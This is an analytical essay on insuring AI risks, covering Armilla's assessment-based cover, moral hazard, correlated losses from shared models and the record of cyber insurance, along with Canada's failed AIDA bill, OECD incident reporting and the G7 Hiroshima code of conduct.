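An assessment that is usually right still leaves much of the problem unsolved. Suppose it classifies nine firms in ten correctly. To allow for errors, the insurer charges $39,000 to a firm that passes and $111,000 to a firm that fails. The riskier firm then pays an average of $103,800 and the safer one $46,200, so the safeguard now saves a firm $57,600 on average.

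| The riskier firm's situation | Average yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $60,000 in expected losses |
| Insurance, with the firm's risk known exactly | $90,000 in premiums |
| Insurance, with nine firms in ten classified correctly | $57,600 in premiums |
| Insurance, with the same price for everyone | Nothing |

In this example, the assessment has to be correct about 94 per cent of the time for the lower premium to cover the safeguard's cost. At 90 per cent, the firm has slightly less reason to buy the safeguard with insurance than without it. This is *moral hazard*, in which insured firms take less care because someone else will pay. Insurers can reduce it by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder or by making the safeguard a condition of cover.

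The table assumes that an uninsured firm could pay the full $2 million. A firm with only $500,000 would go bankrupt first, so without insurance the safeguard would save it $15,000 a year in expected losses. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) makes this point about AI developers, which could cause more damage than they can pay for. Insurance can improve these developers' incentives because the insurer has to hold money for losses that the developers would otherwise leave to victims or taxpayers. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a competitor of Armilla, though he finished the research behind the article before joining the company.

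### Testing without a claims history

A firm's own record would not help the insurer much, because in the invented example even the riskier firm has a 66 per cent chance of going ten years without a loss, compared with 90 per cent for the safer firm. Insurers usually solve this by pooling the records of many similar firms over many years, which they cannot yet do for AI. Losses so far have also ranged from 812 Canadian dollars over an Air Canada chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The Geneva Association found that generative AI failed three of the nine criteria insurers use to judge whether they can insure a risk. One was information asymmetry, because companies know far more about their AI than insurers do.

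Armilla estimates risk by examining the AI system itself. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Thaler (2025) that the company could "project out the probability of that model failing" without years of claims. Trout also thinks critics overstate the problem of missing data, because every new risk lacks a history and insurers can test live AI systems much more cheaply than they could test nuclear reactors. By his account, nuclear insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at roughly one in 400 for each year a reactor operated, which was about the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time put it at one in 20,000.

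This shows that insurers can sometimes price a new risk well, but Ramakrishnan's claim covers only part of what they need to know. A test may show how often a chatbot gives wrong advice. The insurer also has to estimate how often customers will act on the advice, suffer a loss, sue and win. By January 2026 Armilla had carried out more than 500 AI evaluations, which should help it estimate error rates. It would need insurance claims to check the other estimates, and its product announcements report none.

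Tests can also miss changes after launch. On the February 2026 panel with Dawson, Sue Turner, a governance adviser and non-executive director of an insurance company, gave the example of the property company Zillow. As Buckley recorded, its house-pricing algorithm worked in testing but lost $300 million in real market conditions. Some insurers hope to monitor systems continuously. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor its clients' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. If this works, insurers could adjust the price as a system and its risk change, but they would need much more access to their customers' operations.

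### Lessons from cyber insurance

Dawson and Wahl expect AI insurance to develop much as cyber insurance did, with exclusions from ordinary policies creating demand for separate ones. This succeeded in selling cyber policies, but whether it also improved security is disputed. The record of cyber insurance is the best available evidence on whether insurers can change what companies do with technology.

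Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurance had largely failed as a form of regulation. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, kept their security requirements shallow and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance more attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes companies reduce their risks.

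Lukasz Szpruch told the techUK panel much the same. He said insurers relied on superficial questionnaires because thorough security assessments were difficult, and when one insurer asked for more, companies often chose a less intrusive competitor. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, takes a more favourable view of the same history, citing the "lengthy questionnaire" as evidence that insurers made companies adopt safeguards. But a questionnaire records what a company says it does, which is the problem Dawson identified with policies that nobody tests.

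Trout accepts many of these criticisms and replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. He recommends that AI insurers likewise require customers to meet a robust safety standard before issuing them a policy. This would avoid some of the difficulty in the pricing example, because an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. Competition remains a problem, because a customer who dislikes the requirement can look for an insurer that does not impose it.

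Dawson's best evidence that Armilla resists this pressure is that it has turned applicants away, which shows that it is willing to lose some customers. According to Armilla AI's *From Paper Policies to Real Oversight* (2026), he told a Mozilla Ventures panel that applicants had been unable to get cover because their governance and monitoring were "too thin", even though their models were not inherently unsafe. In a written answer after the techUK event, its panel said that Armilla often refers such companies to advisers who can help them qualify. The evidence would be stronger if Armilla reported how many rejected applicants came back with better controls, and how many went elsewhere or continued without insurance.

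### Losses from a shared model

Insurance usually works because customers do not all suffer losses at once. If an insurer covers 100 of the safer firms in the invented example, it collects $3 million a year and expects to pay $2 million. If the firms' losses are independent, five or more firms will have a loss in the same year only about once in 300 years. But if all 100 firms use the same AI model and a fault in it affects them all, the insurer owes $200 million at once, or about 67 years of premiums. The expected yearly loss is still $2 million, so an insurer that judged each firm separately would not notice the difference.

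This is a realistic concern because a few companies supply the models behind many products. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Turner warned that insurers may not even know which of their customers depend on the same system. Armilla's assessments could help, since an insurer that knows which model each customer uses can limit its total exposure to each model, though this would also restrict how much cover it could sell. Dawson expects incident response and systemic risks to be "the biggest topic" in 2030.

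The developers of those models are the hardest to insure. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million in October 2025, which is far more than Armilla's $25 million limit but only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive can set money aside for losses, but Trout points out that it is not independent enough to restrain its owner. If these developers relied on captives, insurance would put the least outside pressure on the companies whose mistakes could spread furthest.

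Trout prefers a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers. Each developer would pay according to its risk and would have a reason to watch the others, because it would share the cost of their accidents. For losses too large for any private insurer to cover, he proposed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that governments charge developers a premium based on risk and spend the money on safety research. CSIS also recommends preparing a government backstop, but notes that AI is harder to cover this way than nuclear power. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. These proposals go well beyond the private market that Dawson and Wahl describe, and most require government action.

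### Safer AI and fewer claims

An insurer that prices risk accurately may still find cheaper ways to reduce claims than making AI safer. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had been attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the risk of losing a lawsuit but made it harder for the company to prevent another attack. Trout proposes legislation that would make companies disclose incidents and clarify who is liable for them. He cites the American workers' compensation laws of the 1910s, which made employers responsible for injuries at work. Once the law had settled who would pay, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

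Contracts currently put much of the cost of AI failures on the companies that use AI. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees from the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. An employer might therefore pay a higher premium because of a model fault that it cannot repair. It can switch models or add its own checks. A large customer might persuade the developer to fix the fault, but a small customer may stop using the system. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025), Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, warned that the lack of EU-level regulation could hurt small European companies if insurance became too expensive. Less use of AI would mean fewer AI accidents, but it would not make the systems safer, which is what Dawson promises.

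Dawson's employer, Armilla, sells the insurance he recommends, and in 2024 his own job included finding clients. Armilla gains when other insurers exclude AI and when customers need an assessment to qualify for cover. His argument may still be right, and his work has given him direct knowledge of why underwriters reject applicants, but his confidence, like Trout's, is no substitute for independent evidence. The support of Chaucer and other insurers shows that they expect to make money from AI policies. They could do so by charging enough on average, as cyber insurers do, without making any customer safer. Testing Dawson's claim would require comparing harm at similar companies with and without this insurance, and Armilla's launch announcements include no such comparison.

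A comparison based only on insurance claims would miss some of the people Dawson and Nonnecke wrote about. An applicant who never learns that software ranked her last is unlikely to sue, so the employer's insurer will probably never pay a claim over her rejection.

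## Canada's AI bill and international agreements

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have made companies look for bias before anyone complained. Such a requirement can protect a job applicant who never learns that software rejected her. The government introduced AIDA in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also included a new privacy law for businesses, but Parliament never passed the bill.

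There is little public record of Dawson's views on AIDA. His clearest comments come from an April 2023 interview in *Businesses warn Ottawa's proposal for AI rules are too vague* (Hemmadi, 2023). He had been a senior adviser on AI and data policy at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry ministry behind the bill, from August 2021 to May 2022. He left a month before the bill appeared, and it is not clear whether he worked on it.

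### A bill without the details

AIDA required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased output, check that their safeguards worked, and publish a plain-language description of each system. They also had to tell the minister if a system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. According to Blakes' *Federal Government Proposes New Law*, the bill also made it an offence to supply or use a system likely to cause serious harm, and created a commissioner to help the minister enforce the rules. Fines could reach $25 million or 5 per cent of a firm's revenue.

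But the bill did not define "high-impact". The cabinet would do that later in regulations, which would also specify what companies had to do. The government promised six months of discussions before it wrote the regulations and three more months after it had a draft, so AIDA could not take effect before 2025.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Toronto AI company Cohere, told Hemmadi he had "no idea" whether the law would apply to his firm. General Motors worried that AIDA's definitions might cover automatic emergency braking, which motor vehicle law already regulates.

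Dawson defended the government's approach. Given the speed and complexity of AI, he said, "it makes a lot of sense to have skeletal legislation foreshadowing regulations". He contrasted it with the EU's draft AI Act, which listed high-risk systems in detail and already needed changes to deal with generative AI. He suggested that the government give companies more certainty by encouraging them to assess their systems against existing standards, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The final regulations could then build on standards that companies already knew, as in aviation and cybersecurity.

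This would have helped companies that knew AIDA covered them, but it would have helped Gomez little, because a company can learn from a standard how to manage or test a system but not whether a Canadian law applies to it. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who sat on the minister's AI advisory council, also disputed the claim that regulations would make the law more flexible. "The regulation-making process is not particularly agile," she said in Tech Newsday's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* (2023). She thought the government was asking Parliament to sign "a blank cheque".

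Others also expected standards to support the law. In March 2023, the Responsible AI Institute anticipated rules on when complying with a standard or certification programme would create a "presumption of conformity" with some of AIDA's requirements, in *Canada's clarification of the proposed AI and Data Act is a welcome step*. Harmonised standards work this way in the EU. The Standards Council of Canada cited AIDA in its *SCC AI Accreditation Pilot Lessons Learned Report* (2024) as an example of regulation that management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 could support. A presumption of conformity would probably have brought more business to firms like Armilla.

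The bill's audit power was much narrower than the testing Dawson recommends. The minister could order an audit only with reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules, and could let the company audit itself instead of hiring an independent auditor. A vendor might therefore have sold biased hiring software for years without an outside test, unless later regulations required one.

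### Support, opposition and the 2023 amendments

A week after Dawson's comments appeared, researchers and technology executives published a letter urging Parliament to pass AIDA before the summer. In *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law*, Hemmadi (2023) counted 78 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the Montreal research institute Mila. They called the bill "directionally sound" and, like Dawson, thought that regulations and standards would let it adapt as AI changed. Mila circulated the letter, which was not entirely independent of the government. One of the institute's executives wrote in an email seeking signatures that the minister had "solicited the support" of his advisory council, which Bengio co-chaired.

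In September 2023, 45 organisations and experts signed OpenMedia's *Joint letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), which called for AIDA to be removed from Bill C-27. They supported AI regulation and thought a better bill could still take effect in 2025. They objected that the government had held no public consultation and that leaving the details to regulations was "diminishing democratic accountability". The bill also exempted technology controlled by national security agencies. The signatories warned that systems below the high-impact threshold could do serious harm in combination while escaping regulation.

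The signatories' most serious objection was perhaps to the regulator. The industry ministry's job was to help the AI industry grow, and AIDA would also have made it responsible for policing that industry, with a commissioner working under the same ministry. Nonnecke and Dawson saw a similar conflict of interest in companies that certify themselves, though under AIDA the regulator would have had it. The signatories also complained that AIDA did not require human rights impact assessments, which Nonnecke and Dawson had wanted such laws to require. Dawson raised neither problem in the remarks that Hemmadi reported.

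The government answered some of the criticism in November 2023. In a letter to the House of Commons industry committee, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) proposed amendments that defined high-impact systems by their intended use. There were seven classes:

- decisions about employment, including hiring and promotion
- decisions about who receives a service, at what price and in what order
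- biometric identification without consent, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind
- moderating and ranking content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about people who appear before them
- police work

Hiring software was now clearly covered, and the ministry mentioned biased ranking of applicants. The cabinet could still add, change or remove classes, but would have to consider the severity of possible harm, the effect on human rights and whether other laws already dealt with the problem. The amendments also proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems, which addressed part of Gomez's question. This was a reasonable compromise between Dawson's skeletal law and a fixed list, since companies would know which systems were covered and the government could still update the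 list without a new Act.

It won over some critics. AI Governance & Safety Canada (2024), a non-profit group, thought the bill could now offer "significant protection" with a few more changes. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) still wanted the scope and other important details in the law itself. Businesses wanted this so they could plan, and rights groups wanted it so that Parliament would decide. Both opposed leaving these details out of the law, an approach Dawson had defended.

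In April 2024, nearly 60 signatories asked the government to withdraw AIDA, consult the public and introduce a revised version. According to ICLMG's *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024), the government had budgeted $2 billion to stimulate the AI industry and $5.1 million for the AI commissioner, an eighth of what the privacy commissioner received. With $5.1 million, the AI commissioner would have found even a well-drafted law hard to enforce.

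The bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025, which ended all unfinished government bills. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributed AIDA's failure to flaws in its drafting and development that the amendments had not fixed. The technology lawyer Ariel Laver recalled in Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* that some in the industry had feared AIDA would be stricter than the EU's Act, while rights groups had thought it too weak. AIDA left so much to regulations that either side could have proved right.

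### Canada without AIDA

Canada has no general AI law in AIDA's place. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers only the government's own systems. Companies can sign a voluntary code on generative AI, launched in 2023, which had 46 signatories by March 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). The government opened the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in November 2024 to study AI risks and ways to reduce them.

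In June 2026 the government released a national strategy, "AI for All", built around sovereignty, economic opportunity and public trust. It proposes a Trusted AI Certification Program and a tool to help smaller companies assess their readiness to use AI. In *Building Trust through Governance*, Coutinho and Potts (2026) object that the strategy puts AI literacy and adoption ahead of regulation and lacks clear details on implementation. The government attributes Canadians' low trust in AI to low literacy, but the KPMG study it relies on also found that 75 per cent of Canadians thought better regulation was necessary. Low trust may therefore reflect how few rules govern AI as well as how poorly people understand it.

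The certification programme is the part closest to Dawson's interests. Its value will depend on whether the certificate covers the AI system itself or, like ISO/IEC 42001, only how a company manages AI. Coutinho and Potts want certification to require UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, in which a company must identify and consult the groups a system affects. This would bring back some of what Nonnecke and Dawson proposed in 2021, though a vendor could avoid the assessment by not applying for a certificate.

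Bill C-36 would modernise privacy law and recognise a fundamental right to privacy, and Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission, according to Mondaq. Neither of these new bills is a general replacement for AIDA, and the lawyers interviewed by Canadian Lawyer thought a general replacement was unlikely. In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota see an advantage in not having one. They argue that another set of national rules would isolate Canada and add to companies' costs, and that the country should work on making existing rules compatible.

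The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had offered the industry committee an alternative closer to Dawson's work. Her *Submission on Bill C 27* proposes that the government set the targets AI systems have to meet and license private regulators, which would compete to make sure that companies meet them. *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future*, a 2025 article in The Hill Times, revived the idea after AIDA died. Like Dawson, Hadfield relies on private firms for much of the checking, but her regulators would need a government licence, which they could presumably lose for approving unsafe systems. That would discourage the competition on price that Szpruch feared among assessors, provided that the government supervised the regulators well.

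### The OECD and incident reports

Dawson has also worked on AI governance through the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Its AI Principles, adopted in 2019, call for AI that respects human rights and is transparent, safe and accountable, but they do not bind governments or companies. Innovating Canada credits Canada and France with an important part in developing them. While Dawson was at Element AI, the World Economic Forum described him as active in OECD work, and the OECD lists him as a member of its expert groups on AI incidents and on AI risk and accountability. Neither biography mentions him drafting the principles, so his own part in developing them is less clear.

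The OECD's work has had some effect on national law. Canada's 2023 amendments brought AIDA's definition of an AI system closer to the OECD's, partly to make the bill compatible with rules elsewhere. With a shared definition, a company doesn't have to work out separately in each country whether its software counts as AI.

The group on incidents deals with the shortage of data on AI failures, which matters directly to Armilla. If companies reported failures in a common format, assessors would know what to test for. For example, a report that one hiring tool had penalised career breaks would give them a reason to check other hiring tools for the same fault. Insurers could see which failures recur and, if reports named the underlying model, which of their customers might suffer the same loss.

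Incident reports are still a poor substitute for claims data. Suppose 20 reports of biased shortlists concern a hiring product used by 10,000 employers, and five concern a product used by 500. The second product has fewer reports but five times the rate, at one per 100 employers rather than one per 500. An insurer therefore needs to know how widely companies use each system, as well as how much each failure cost. It also needs reports of failures that never reached the news, which companies have little reason to volunteer. AIDA's duty to notify the minister of material harm might have produced some of those reports.

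### The Hiroshima Process

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems in October 2023. Under the code, developers should test for risks before and after release, publicly report what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents and support technical standards. Canada took part in the G7 discussions, which the industry ministry cited in its case for amending AIDA.

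In 2025 the OECD began publishing reports in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to take part. The common questions make it easier to compare developers, and an assessor could use the answers to decide what to examine. But reporting is voluntary, and companies do not need to have their answers independently checked. An insurer that relied on the reports would repeat the mistake that cyber insurers made with questionnaires. The code applies to developers of advanced systems, so a vendor that builds hiring software on one of their models may have nothing to report.
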